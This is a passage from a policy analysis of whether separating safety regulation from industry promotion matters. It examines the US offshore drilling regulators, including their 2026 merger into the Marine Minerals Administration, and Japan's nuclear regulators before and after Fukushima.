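The table gives yearly averages calculated from BSEE's incident counts. The first period covers the last four fiscal years before ONRR left, and the second begins on the day BSEE opened. The figures are for fiscal years through 2017 and calendar years from 2018.

| Average per year | 2007–2010 | 2012–2017 | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of well control | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
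| Spills of a barrel or more | 56 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Injuries | 292 | 248 | 179 | 204 |
| Fires | 135 | 103 | 91 | 154 |
| Gas releases | 23 | 15 | 39 | 101 |

Losses of well control are the incidents most like Macondo, but there are too few of them to support a firm conclusion. Operators reported 15 in the first four years and 39 in the fourteen and a quarter years from BSEE's opening to the end of 2025. At a constant rate, about 12 of those 54 would have fallen in the first period, so the difference could easily be chance.

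Spills fell much further, but most of the drop came before the split. Operators reported 73 in fiscal 2007 and 10 in fiscal 2011, when BOEMRE still handled both leasing and safety. Drilling was also unusually low in 2011 because of the moratorium that followed the blowout.

Reported fires and gas releases have risen sharply. Reported gas releases went from 20 in 2019 to 73 in 2020 and 121 in 2025. Part of the increase may be due to better reporting and oversight. BSEE issued new guidance in 2019 on which incidents companies must report. Evidence of a reportable fire can now include soot, charring or a smell, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Before the blowout, the government had no record of most small leaks.

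Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, since the Deepwater Horizon had a good injury record before the blowout. The National Academies also warn against reading too much into a quiet period. After a series of major offshore accidents in the 1980s, about twenty years passed before the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009 and Macondo in 2010. Nearly fifteen years without another Macondo is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. At the invented odds used earlier, 1 in 500 a year with careful regulation and 1 in 100 with neglect, the chance of a run that long is 97 percent with careful regulation and still 86 percent with neglect.

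Inspection results have a similar weakness. Inspectors found fewer violations per drilling inspection in 2021 than in 2011. Companies may have become more careful, but the National Academies point out that inspectors' willingness to cite violations can change with policy and the administration.

### New rules or new structure?

Even a clear fall in accidents would not show that the split had caused it, because the government changed its safety rules at about the same time. BOEMRE issued the two most important early rules in October 2010, while a single director was still responsible for leasing and safety. One set standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventers, and the other required companies to have safety management systems. A combined agency could evidently write strict rules when its political superiors wanted them.

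The 2016 well-control rule is the best candidate for a benefit of the new structure, since BSEE wrote it as a separate bureau. BSEE testified to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee that the rule combined recommendations from investigations of the blowout, covering blowout preventers, well design, cementing and real-time well monitoring. But in 2019, under President Trump, BSEE loosened parts of the rule, including the requirements for real-time monitoring and for outside inspectors approved by BSEE. In 2023, under President Biden, it tightened some of the blowout preventer requirements again. BSEE's place in the department was the same each time, so the change of president explains these revisions better than the structure does.

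They also support the commission's case for a fixed term. A director the new president could not replace might have resisted the 2019 changes, though a secretary with authority over the rules could still have insisted on them.

Better evidence that structure had an effect comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and served as BOEM's acting director. He told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that the split automatically put a safety official in the regular meetings between political leaders and bureau heads. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up only after an accident. MMS's former directors had complained that royalties took up their time, and creating a separate bureau dealt with that problem without any new rule. However, Cruickshank was describing access to decision-makers,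 and nobody has measured whether that access made wells safer.

The National Academies list the creation of BSEE, the safety management requirement and the new well-control rules as improvements since 2010. The available data cannot show how much credit each deserves. The United States has only one federal offshore regulator, so there is no similar agency to compare it with that got the new rules without being split.

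### Order 3451 and the Marine Minerals Administration

Ryan Zinke, interior secretary in the first Trump administration, considered recombining BOEM and BSEE in 2017. The second Trump administration announced the merger in April 2026, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Secretary's Order 3451 on July 10. The order immediately created the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) and gave it all the functions, staff and powers of both bureaus. It also revoked Order 3302 and overrode any conflicting parts of Order 3299. Burgum relied on the same 1950 authority as Watt and Salazar, so he did not need a vote in Congress.

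Burgum's main argument, in the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, is that two bureaus with a common mission had duplicated each other's management, computer systems and support staff, though he didn't estimate what this had cost. The bureaus already shared regional offices in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. He also argued that a single bureau could move experts to where they were needed, consider safety at every stage from leasing to the removal of old platforms, and better serve the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities."

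The complaint about duplication dates back to at least 1982. When Congress funded MMS that year, a House committee welcomed the end of the earlier division between agencies, which it blamed for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars," according to Hogue.

Burgum responded to the case for the split by writing that reviews of the disaster had found its root causes to be primarily "operational failures by companies and operators, not organizational deficiencies" within MMS. His point about the companies matches the National Commission's findings. But Graham and Reilly also told Congress that government rules had not covered several key causes of the blowout, and they asked for a separate safety agency. According to a National Academies summary, the commission's chief counsel also judged the MMS regulatory structure inadequate for the risks of deepwater drilling. Finding the companies at fault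 does not settle how to organize the regulator responsible for catching such failures.

ONRR will stay separate under its own assistant secretary, to avoid "any future potential conflicts of interest" over revenue. But the 2026 order recombines leasing with safety regulation, which fits badly with the history of MMS, where leasing was much closer than revenue collection to the work of approving wells.

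The merger changes less at the top. The MMA's director reports to the assistant secretary who supervised both BOEM and BSEE and could already trade leasing against safety. But the director can now settle disagreements between the leasing and safety sides, and the assistant secretary may never hear of them.

Burgum gave the director nine months, until April 2027, to settle the MMA's internal structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. The director must also expand and modernize the inspection program and report on that work by July 2027. Until the director tells them otherwise, staff can keep using the authority they held in the old bureaus. The most important open choice is whether regional directors will again supervise both leasing staff and inspectors, as they did at MMS. If inspectors report separately to a safety chief in Washington,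 the MMA will at least have separation between units.

### The dispute over the merger

On July 8, two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate. They warned in their letter (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026) that the Interior Department might be "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety oversight. They asked whether the department had set measurable goals for the merger, planned the transition, secured enough staff and scientific expertise, and protected permit decisions from outside influence. They also asked how it would consult tribes, states and others about seabed mining. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, reports that GAO confirmed it had received the request and was considering whether to take it up. Senator Jeff Merkley had already accused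 Burgum of breaking the law by failing to notify Congress in advance.

The National Commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless." Juliette Kayyem, who coordinated work on the government's spill response while at the Department of Homeland Security, told Northey and Stevenson that licensing "starts to overwhelm" safety when one agency does both. She also rejected efficiency as a goal, arguing that safety rules for dangerous industries are supposed to slow companies down.

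Cruickshank thought a merged bureau could still make safety a priority if its leaders designed it that way. "It's just a question of whether that's what management wants to happen," he said. His view deserves weight because he had seen both arrangements from the inside and described a real advantage of the split. It also supports much of the critics' case, because if safety depends on what managers want, it can lose its priority when the managers change. The commission proposed a statute and a fixed term to guard against that.

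The oil industry does not seem to have pushed hard for the merger. James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for offshore companies, said the industry had regarded the breakup of MMS as unnecessary but not "inherently objectionable." He attributed the merger to the government's plans for seabed mining. A lobbyist for a seabed mining company was more enthusiastic and hoped for faster decisions.

Staffing may matter more than structure in the next few years. BOEM and BSEE together had about 1,500 full-time employees under the Biden administration and about 1,000 in 2026. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut staff by a further 20 percent, to 874, and funding by 42 percent. House appropriators proposed smaller funding cuts of 20 percent for BOEM and 11 percent for BSEE. Meanwhile, the workload is growing because a 2025 budget law requires more lease sales in the Gulf and off Alaska, and the MMA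 must also regulate a seabed mining industry that does not yet exist in US waters.

Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and that he was moving communications, computing and personnel staff into his own office. Some of the fall in staff numbers may therefore reflect transfers, but hundreds of offshore employees took buyouts or retired early. Cruickshank noted that staff who had worked on offshore wind could move to oil and gas, and that new leases create little work until companies decide to drill. But the top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment in the fall of 2025 that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" for the leasing it already had. After reporters picked up the comment, the administration put him on leave, even though BSEE was still a separate bureau.

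### The MMA's first months

Matthew Giacona, who had been running BOEM, became the MMA's acting director, so the first head of the merged bureau came from the leasing side. Within a week of its creation, the MMA proposed terms for the first federal sale of deep-sea mineral leases, off American Samoa. Schuler (*Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*, 2026) described this as one of the bureau's first major actions. The proposal does not authorize mining, and the MMA must take further steps before it can hold the sale.

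On August 3 the MMA proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The Interior Department had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, with existing requirements staying in force during the transition. The proposal does not break that promise until it becomes a final rule, but it shows the direction in which the administration wants to change the rules. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, reported that this was the Trump administration's second attempt to ease them. The first came while BSEE was a separate bureau, so the merger can hardly explain why the administration wants to ease the rules.

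The MMA also narrowed its table of safety data. The August 2026 edition, BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026), covers only the injuries, working hours and small spills that companies report on one annual form. Earlier editions included incidents and inspections as well. The MMA said readers had confused the different kinds of data, and it still publishes the incident and inspection figures elsewhere on its website.

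GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, published on November 5, 2026, found problems in the government's preparation for another large spill. The rules for companies' spill response plans date from 1997 and are the same ones under which MMS approved the BP plan that mentioned walruses. BSEE began trying to update them soon after it opened in 2011, but as of May 2026 its proposed rule was stalled within the Interior Department. BSEE was also carrying out fewer spill preparedness checks than in 2019, partly because it had fewer staff, and it had met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises in only one of seven years.

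## Japan's nuclear safety agency inside the industry ministry before Fukushima

### NISA's place in the ministry

Japan set up NISA in January 2001, after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura. In September 1999, workers there accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died from the radiation. The Science and Technology Agency had licensed the plant without properly assessing its hazards, and its inspections later missed the operator's violations, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

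A reorganization of the central government moved the regulation of fuel plants to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose predecessor had licensed commercial reactors since 1978. About 90 of the first 260 employees of the ministry's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) came from the Science and Technology Agency. The government meant to strengthen safety regulation, but the reorganization also put more of that regulation under the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

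NISA was attached to METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned Japan's energy supply and promoted nuclear power. NISA assessed applications to build or alter reactors, but the METI minister signed the licenses. Under a law that the Supreme Court of Japan later quoted in a judgment on the accident, the minister could also make a company repair, move or stop using equipment that did not meet technical standards. The law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, but in practice the minister was responsible for both and had to recognize and settle the conflict.

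A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was outside METI. Its five members, appointed by the prime minister, wrote the guides that NISA used as licensing criteria and reviewed NISA's work on each reactor license. The minister had to consider the commission's opinion but did not have to follow it. As of 2007, the two bodies had never disagreed over a license. That could mean NISA did its work well, or that the second review added little.

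NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety in 2007, in two main groups. "Policy makers" joined METI from university and moved between its departments, usually staying at NISA for about three years. "Experts" came in mid-career, mostly from private companies, and tended to stay. Another 460 people worked for the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a technical body that carried out some of NISA's inspections. The government created it in 2003, after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, was found to have falsified safety records.

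Officials also took jobs in the industry when they retired, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven." Toru Ishida, who ran the energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011. Industry experts also went to work for NISA's technical body, according to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Acton and Hibbs think NISA could hardly have done without these experts, but that those on loan from a company might hesitate to criticize it.

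### The IAEA's review of 2007

At Japan's request, ten foreign experts, mostly senior regulators, spent six days reviewing NISA in June 2007. In their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), they judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. The trade press later described this as independence from METI, but the finding did not cover independence from the METI minister, whose powers NISA exercised on the minister's behalf.

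The review relied heavily on NISA's self-assessment, along with interviews, documents and the observation of one inspection. The IAEA says such reviews are not inspections or audits. The favorable judgment is therefore better evidence that NISA's formal arrangements met international standards than that its staff could resist pressure.

The 2007 reviewers did find weaknesses that mattered later. They thought frequent staff rotation, especially among senior managers, could threaten effective regulation. NISA had no established procedure for settling internal disputes and no formal system for staff to raise safety concerns. The responsibilities of NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the technical body seemed "intertwined." The Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) reports that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, later said the team had also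 raised problems with inspections but that Japan never acted on them.

NISA seemed to the team to "direct and overrule" the power companies instead of listening to them, and it made many detailed decisions itself. Acton and Hibbs heard a related complaint, that Japanese rules made companies seek approval for work with little or no bearing on safety. The team's impression fits poorly with the idea of a timid regulator, but a regulator can be strict about paperwork and still avoid demanding expensive changes to a plant.

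### What NISA knew and did

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat. On March 11, 2011, the earthquake cut all six external power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, and the plant switched to diesel generators. About 45 minutes later, the tsunami knocked out eleven of the twelve generators in service and destroyed the pumps that carried heat to the sea. It also flooded the batteries at two of the three operating reactors. The plant's safety had therefore depended on correctly judging how high the sea could rise and how long a power loss could last.

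#### The tsunami estimates

The plant's license was based on a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 meters, the height waves from an earthquake in Chile had reached on the Fukushima coast in 1960. TEPCO put the seawater pumps 4 meters above sea level and the main buildings at 10 meters. In 2002 it voluntarily raised its estimate to 5.7 meters, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The new estimate was higher than the base of the pumps, but NISA neither reviewed the calculation nor updated the license. A senior NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that the agency had neither "commissioned nor reviewed" any computer studies of how high a tsunami could rise at the plant.

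Also in 2002, a government earthquake research body estimated a 20 percent chance that a magnitude 8 earthquake along the Japan Trench would cause a tsunami within 30 years. This "long-term assessment" became central to the lawsuits after the accident. In 2017 a Fukushima court ruled that the assessment should have allowed TEPCO and the government to foresee a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters, according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017).

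Geologists meanwhile found layers of sediment from much older tsunamis and concluded that huge waves had flooded the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. A record covering all of Japan and its surroundings lists twelve tsunamis higher than 10 meters since 1498, or about one every 43 years.

In 2008 TEPCO ran preliminary simulations of tsunamis from larger earthquakes, including a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and found that water could rise more than 15 meters above sea level at the plant. TEPCO said it doubted the results and planned to study them further with the civil engineers' society, but that work apparently never happened. The company gave the results to NISA on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

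NISA could not have acted on results that TEPCO had not given it, but it knew about the tsunami of 869. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura raised it before a government panel reviewing the plant's earthquake safety and asked why TEPCO had left it out. NISA did not make TEPCO strengthen its defenses in response.

Acton and Hibbs acknowledge that such warnings are much easier to spot after a disaster. Government seismologists had been predicting an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, north of the plant, and the magnitude of 9.0 surprised them. But a regulator did not have to predict that earthquake to check TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 5.7 meters.

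#### Earthquake reinforcement

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its earthquake guide, and NISA told companies to compare their existing plants with it and report by 2009. TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports in June 2009 and decided internally to delay the final ones until 2016. NISA told TEPCO in its reviews that it still had a lot to do, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but left the timetable to the company. By March 2011 TEPCO had done none of the work on reactors 1 to 3.

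This "back-check" was weaker than backfitting, which would have obliged existing plants to meet the new standard. The delay also postponed a review of tsunami risk, because the 2006 guide was the commission's first to mention tsunamis explicitly. The guide required plants to withstand a tsunami that "could be appropriately postulated to occur even if rarely," but didn't specify a height. The delay's effect on earthquake damage is less clear. TEPCO and NISA said the shaking had not broken any critical safety equipment, but NAIIC, the parliamentary commission, would not rule out such damage.

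#### Flooding and the loss of power

NAIIC found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the main buildings could cut off all power. They also knew that losing the seawater pumps could damage a reactor core. NISA knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing for this, but it gave the company no specific instructions.

Two incidents abroad had already shown the danger of flooding. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and caused a partial loss of power, and in 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at a plant near Madras. After the Blayais flood, French regulators required a reassessment of flood defenses at all 19 of the country's nuclear power stations. The improvements took seven years and cost 110 million euros, an average of about 6 million per station. Industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that Japanese experts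 knew about Blayais, but the experts did not rigorously reexamine their own plants.

Japanese rules on losing power were also weak. A 1990 guide required reactors to withstand only a "short-term" loss of AC power, which the industry took to mean 30 minutes or less. One executive said Japan's grid was so reliable that nobody expected a longer outage.

In the most damaging episode in NAIIC's report, NISA told power companies that they did not need to consider a total loss of power, because it was unlikely and other protections existed, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. NAIIC had to use its legal authority to demand the evidence after NISA failed to respond to several requests. If the companies had offered the argument first, NISA might simply have found it persuasive, but it is harder to defend asking them to justify a decision it had already made.

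#### Severe accidents and the 2011 license extension

Companies could choose whether to adopt measures to limit the damage from accidents that exceeded a plant's design. IAEA reviewers reported in 2007 that these measures were voluntary because officials considered Japanese plants "adequately safe" given the measures that prevented accidents. The government had still strongly urged companies to prepare for severe accidents, and companies had taken some steps, but NAIIC found that some of the resulting equipment had less capacity than the safety equipment for normal operation. NISA also did not apply the protective measures that US regulators had required after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

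In February 2011, a few weeks before the accident, NISA allowed the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years. Its review concentrated on aging parts, as was common in other countries, and did not reconsider the tsunami risk. NISA had never checked the tsunami estimate, and it missed this chance to do so.

#### Public meetings

Of everything NISA did, its involvement in public meetings came closest to promotion. In July 2011 the Chubu Electric Power Company disclosed that NISA had asked it to fill seats and arrange favorable questions from residents at a 2007 forum on using plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant. NISA was supposed to judge whether that fuel was safe. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory shake-up in Japan* (2011) listed such accusations among the reasons for NISA's poor reputation, along with its failure to require better tsunami defenses.

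### What the inquiries concluded

Japan's parliament appointed NAIIC in December 2011. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, chaired the commission, and its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a resident of a town next to the plant. In about six months they held more than 900 hours of hearings, interviewed 1,167 people and visited nuclear plants nine times. Because the commission was independent of the ministries and could demand documents, it was better placed than the IAEA's reviewers to find out how NISA dealt with companies in private.

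NAIIC called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, regulators and TEPCO. It found a "cozy relationship between the operators, the regulators and academic scholars" and concluded that NISA had in effect let TEPCO regulate itself. Power companies had used their industry federation to avoid, weaken or delay rules that might interrupt plant operations, and the commission described the result as regulatory capture.

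The evidence for capture is stronger for NISA than for MMS. NAIIC described the kind of deliberate industry pressure that Carpenter and Moss look for, and had evidence that NISA asked companies what they wanted before it introduced new rules. But lobbying may not explain every decision. NISA's failure to check the 5.7-meter estimate, for example, could also have come from inattention or a lack of expertise.

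The government's inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, put more weight on a failure to imagine the accident. In a December 2011 interim report, which Acton and Hibbs quote, it found that neither TEPCO nor the regulators had prepared for a tsunami larger than the plant was designed for, so staff had no manuals or training for losing power at several reactors at once. It also criticized the operators of reactors 1 and 3 for delays in emergency cooling. Acton and Hibbs thought this unfair, because the crew had worked in darkness and high radiation with few functioning instruments.

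Acton and Hibbs believed better regulation and plant design could have prevented the accident. They were more cautious about causes and found no consensus among the Japanese officials and executives they interviewed. They criticized NISA's lack of independence from METI but thought its dependence on industry was "perhaps even more problematic."

*Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), which compared the parliamentary, government, private and TEPCO investigations, found that they broadly agreed on the fundamental problems and differed more in how harshly they criticized those involved.

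### Was the dual mandate the cause?

Because NISA was part of METI, the ministry's promotion of nuclear power could influence safety regulation. The METI minister was responsible for both promotion and safety, and the government was planning to rely more heavily on nuclear power. It also wanted to keep running about twenty aging reactors that produced around a third of the country's nuclear electricity. Officials who rotated through NISA had reason to avoid expensive orders, since they could expect to return to departments that promoted industry.

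But there is no known order from the energy agency or the minister to leave the plant unprotected from tsunamis. The Nuclear Safety Commission had no duty to promote nuclear power and did not answer to METI, yet it wrote the guide that covered only short power losses, and its guides had no explicit tsunami requirement until 2006. Moving NISA out of METI would not by itself have corrected those guides.

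A shortage of expertise explains some of the same decisions. TEPCO employed people who could model tsunamis at its own plant, but NISA did not have its technical body check their work. Moving officials every two or three years made the shortage worse, but this was the rule across the Japanese government, so a safety agency in another ministry would have faced the same problem. The difference at METI was that officials rotated into jobs promoting the industry.

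Fear of lawsuits and closures could also discourage both sides from tightening the rules. If NISA required stronger protection at an existing plant, residents could ask why it had considered the plant safe before, and a court might order the plant to shut down. TEPCO's reform team acknowledged in October 2012 that the company had worried about lawsuits, public anxiety and having to stop its reactors while it added severe-accident measures. Japanese law made power companies liable for nuclear damage without limit, a rule that Acton and Hibbs report the companies apparently requested to show local residents how confident they were. This liability gave TEPCO a financial reason to prevent an accident, but a disaster seemed remote, while a shutdown would cost the company money immediately.

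This fear would also have affected a regulator with no dual mandate. The dual mandate could have strengthened the fear, since METI would have had to defend its past safety decisions while looking for electricity to replace the closed plant's output.

#### The argument about Japanese culture

Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" in his preface to the English edition of the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. He traced it to cultural habits such as obedience, insularity and a reluctance to question authority, and wrote that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had been in charge. He also criticized the decision to entrust regulation to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power, so he did not regard culture as the only cause.

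The Japanese version of the chairman's preface was vaguer and did not directly mention culture as a factor, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*. The preface was his own message and did not necessarily represent the other members' views. Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture excuses individuals from responsibility. Culture is also too broad an explanation to account for differences between Japanese companies.

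#### The Onagawa plant

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicenter than Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami of about 13 meters struck there too, but all three reactors shut down safely. The plant stood 14.8 meters above sea level, but the earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter, so the main buildings escaped the water by less than a meter. One of the external power lines also survived. Some water still got into the basement of one reactor building.

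The height of the site was mostly Tohoku Electric's decision. When the company was planning the plant in the late 1960s, Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president, argued for high ground and cited the tsunami of 869. At about the same time, TEPCO was cutting down a bluff about 35 meters high to build Fukushima Daiichi's main buildings at 10 meters.

This is hard to reconcile with Kurokawa's claim that other Japanese people would probably have done the same. It also shows that NISA's dual mandate did not make a disaster inevitable at every plant it regulated. But NISA deserves no credit for Onagawa's survival, because both companies chose their sites more than thirty years before NISA existed. NISA later allowed both plants to run, even though one was far better protected than the other. Because there was no firm national standard, safety depended heavily on each company's caution.

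More recently, Chubu Electric raised its own estimate of the earthquakes its Hamaoka plant might face and strengthened the plant, even though the rules did not require the work. A company under the same regulator could therefore go beyond the minimum, which suggests that TEPCO's management was an important cause. However, the comparison cannot show what TEPCO would have done under a regulator that insisted on higher standards.

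### The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2022

Evacuees argued in court that the government shared legal responsibility with TEPCO. They said the 2002 long-term assessment was credible and the government should have used it to order protective measures, according to the Daily Herald (2022). Lower courts reached different conclusions. On June 17, 2022, the Supreme Court found the state not liable in four lawsuits involving about 3,700 people. About 30 similar lawsuits had been filed across Japan, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

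The majority considered whether an order from the METI minister would have prevented the accident. If the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against the tsunami implied by the 2002 assessment, the court thought TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for that tsunami. But the real earthquake was much larger than the one assessed, and water came over the plant's eastern side, while the earlier estimate pointed to flooding mainly from the southeast. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), the court found that an accident would still have been "a substantial possibility" even if the minister had acted.

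The ruling did not settle whether the government should have foreseen a large tsunami. Shinsuke Toyonaga, a lawyer who specializes in nuclear cases, told Stars and Stripes (2022) that the court should have given a unified view of the long-term assessment. The ruling reveals little about how well NISA regulated, because a regulator can neglect a known risk and still escape liability if the plaintiffs cannot show that the order it failed to issue would have prevented the damage.

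Justice Mamoru Miura dissented from the three other judges. He stressed that the law gave the minister authority over tsunami protection because nuclear accidents are so serious. He argued that the minister should have ordered TEPCO to act, and that a seawall combined with watertight protection for important equipment could have prevented the accident.

His dissent is closer to the engineering argument of Acton and Hibbs, who proposed moving generators and batteries to higher ground or putting them in watertight bunkers. Watertight rooms would have offered some protection whichever direction the water came from. The majority's answer depends on the assumption that an order in the 2000s would have led mainly to a seawall. That may fairly describe Japanese practice at the time, but practice was weak partly because regulators had not asked for more.

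Less than a month later, the Tokyo District Court reached a different conclusion in a shareholder case against TEPCO's former executives. It found that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster and ordered four of the executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, or about $94 billion (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*).

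## The Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012

### The law that replaced NISA

Japan's parliament passed a law in June 2012 to replace NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), before the commission it had appointed to investigate the accident (NAIIC) reported in July. The NRA opened on September 19. One stated aim of the *Nuclear Regulation Authority Establishment Act* (2012) is to remove the problems that arose because a single body both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A supplementary article required the government to review the arrangement within three years, in light of NAIIC's report, and to consider moving the NRA to the Cabinet Office. The NRA remained an external agency of the Environment Ministry.

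NAIIC wanted the regulator's chain of command to be independent of the promoters of nuclear power, the power companies and politics. The law is most successful at making it independent of the promoters. According to Katsuta and Suzuki's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2017), the NRA uses its powers without supervision from any higher body. The Environment Ministry does not promote nuclear power, though it is responsible for cutting carbon emissions and so has some interest in keeping reactors running.

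A chair and four other commissioners lead the NRA. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of parliament, for renewable terms of five years. An emergency exception allowed the first five to take office before parliament had voted on them. Nobody who works for a nuclear company can serve. To dismiss a commissioner for misconduct or incapacity, the prime minister must hear the NRA's opinion and get the consent of both houses. NAIIC had recommended that parliament itself choose the commissioners, with advice from a third party.

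The NRA took over the work of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, along with tasks from other bodies, such as preventing the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. NAIIC had asked for this consolidation, but the consolidation also ended the review of each reactor license by a second body. Katsuta and Suzuki list the lack of any independent organization to evaluate the NRA among the problems that remained. The NRA reports to parliament once a year, through the prime minister.

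The law also requires the NRA to disclose its information thoroughly. The NRA streams its review meetings with power companies live and posts the documents and minutes online. NAIIC had also asked for minutes to be published of meetings with politicians and with ministries that promote nuclear power, and a dispute over such meetings arose ten years later.

Parliament made the rule against staff returning to promoting ministries much stricter. The government's draft mainly covered senior officials. According to Shimbun Akahata's *主張/異動ルールの緩和/原子力規制の独立をくずすな* (2026), an editorial in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, the opposition parties insisted on covering all staff. One of them was the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the period since. The law allowed exceptions for "unavoidable" reasons during its first five years, but NAIIC wanted no exceptions.

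The rule stops movement in one direction only, so METI officials can still join the NRA. Tomo Iwabuchi, a Communist member of the upper house, complained in June 2026 that former METI officials had monopolized the top posts in the NRA's secretariat.

On paper, the NRA meets most of the conditions for an independent regulator. No minister responsible for promoting nuclear power can direct its decisions, it has its own legal powers, and its leaders are hard to remove. Its budget has the weakest protection, since the law only requires the government to secure its funding.

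### New standards for old reactors

The NRA's new safety standards took effect in July 2013. The 2012 reforms had introduced backfitting, so the standards applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, and no reactor could restart until the NRA had confirmed that it complied. NISA had let the companies decide when to upgrade existing reactors to meet new standards.

The standards required operators to protect plants against tsunamis with barriers and watertight doors, and to search for faults that had moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. They also made preparation for severe accidents compulsory. Reactors of the type used at Fukushima Daiichi needed filtered vents, which release pressure while trapping much of the radioactive material. Each plant also needed a second control room, at least 100 meters from the main building, in case of a terrorist attack or plane crash.

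By July 2016 the power companies estimated that meeting the standards would cost about $33 billion, according to a newspaper survey that Katsuta and Suzuki cite. They had also decided to close six older or smaller reactors that were not worth upgrading. These costs give some idea of how much money was at stake when NISA decided whether to ask for stronger protection.

The NRA approved ten reactors in the first three and a half years. Approvals then slowed, reaching a total of 17 by September 2023, according to OECD NEA's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024). The NRA approved Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, in July 2025, twelve years after its owner applied. By October 2026, 15 reactors had restarted, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), published by Nippon.com. Fewer run at any one time. In September 2026 the NRA counted 11 in operation and 20 offline,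 out of the 54 Japan had before the accident.

In November 2024 the NRA refused an application for the first time under the new standards. The Japan Atomic Power Company could not rule out an active fault beneath its Tsuruga 2 reactor, and the standards forbid placing important safety buildings above such a fault. The review had taken nine years, partly because NRA staff discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents. The refusal was expensive for the company, which had no reactor in operation.

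The NRA also used its power to stop plants from operating. The Sendai 1 reactor in southern Japan shut down in March 2020 because its owner had missed the deadline for the anti-terrorism facilities. In 2021, after security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the NRA barred the company from moving fuel there. The plant could not restart until the NRA lifted the order in December 2023.

In August 2026, however, the NRA relaxed the deadline that had stopped Sendai 1. Companies previously had five years from the approval of their construction plans to finish the anti-terrorism facilities, and the NRA said it would count the five years from the start of operation instead. This saved the Onagawa 2 reactor from a shutdown in December 2026, according to RYT9's *ญี่ปุ่นขยายเวลาก่อสร้างศูนย์รับมือก่อการร้าย* (2026), a Thai news report. The change is defensible, because a reactor that isn't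 running is less dangerous and the old five-year period included time when companies were still preparing to restart. But the power companies had asked for the change, and it allows a reactor to run for five years without protection that the NRA considers necessary.

### Whether the reform shifted power

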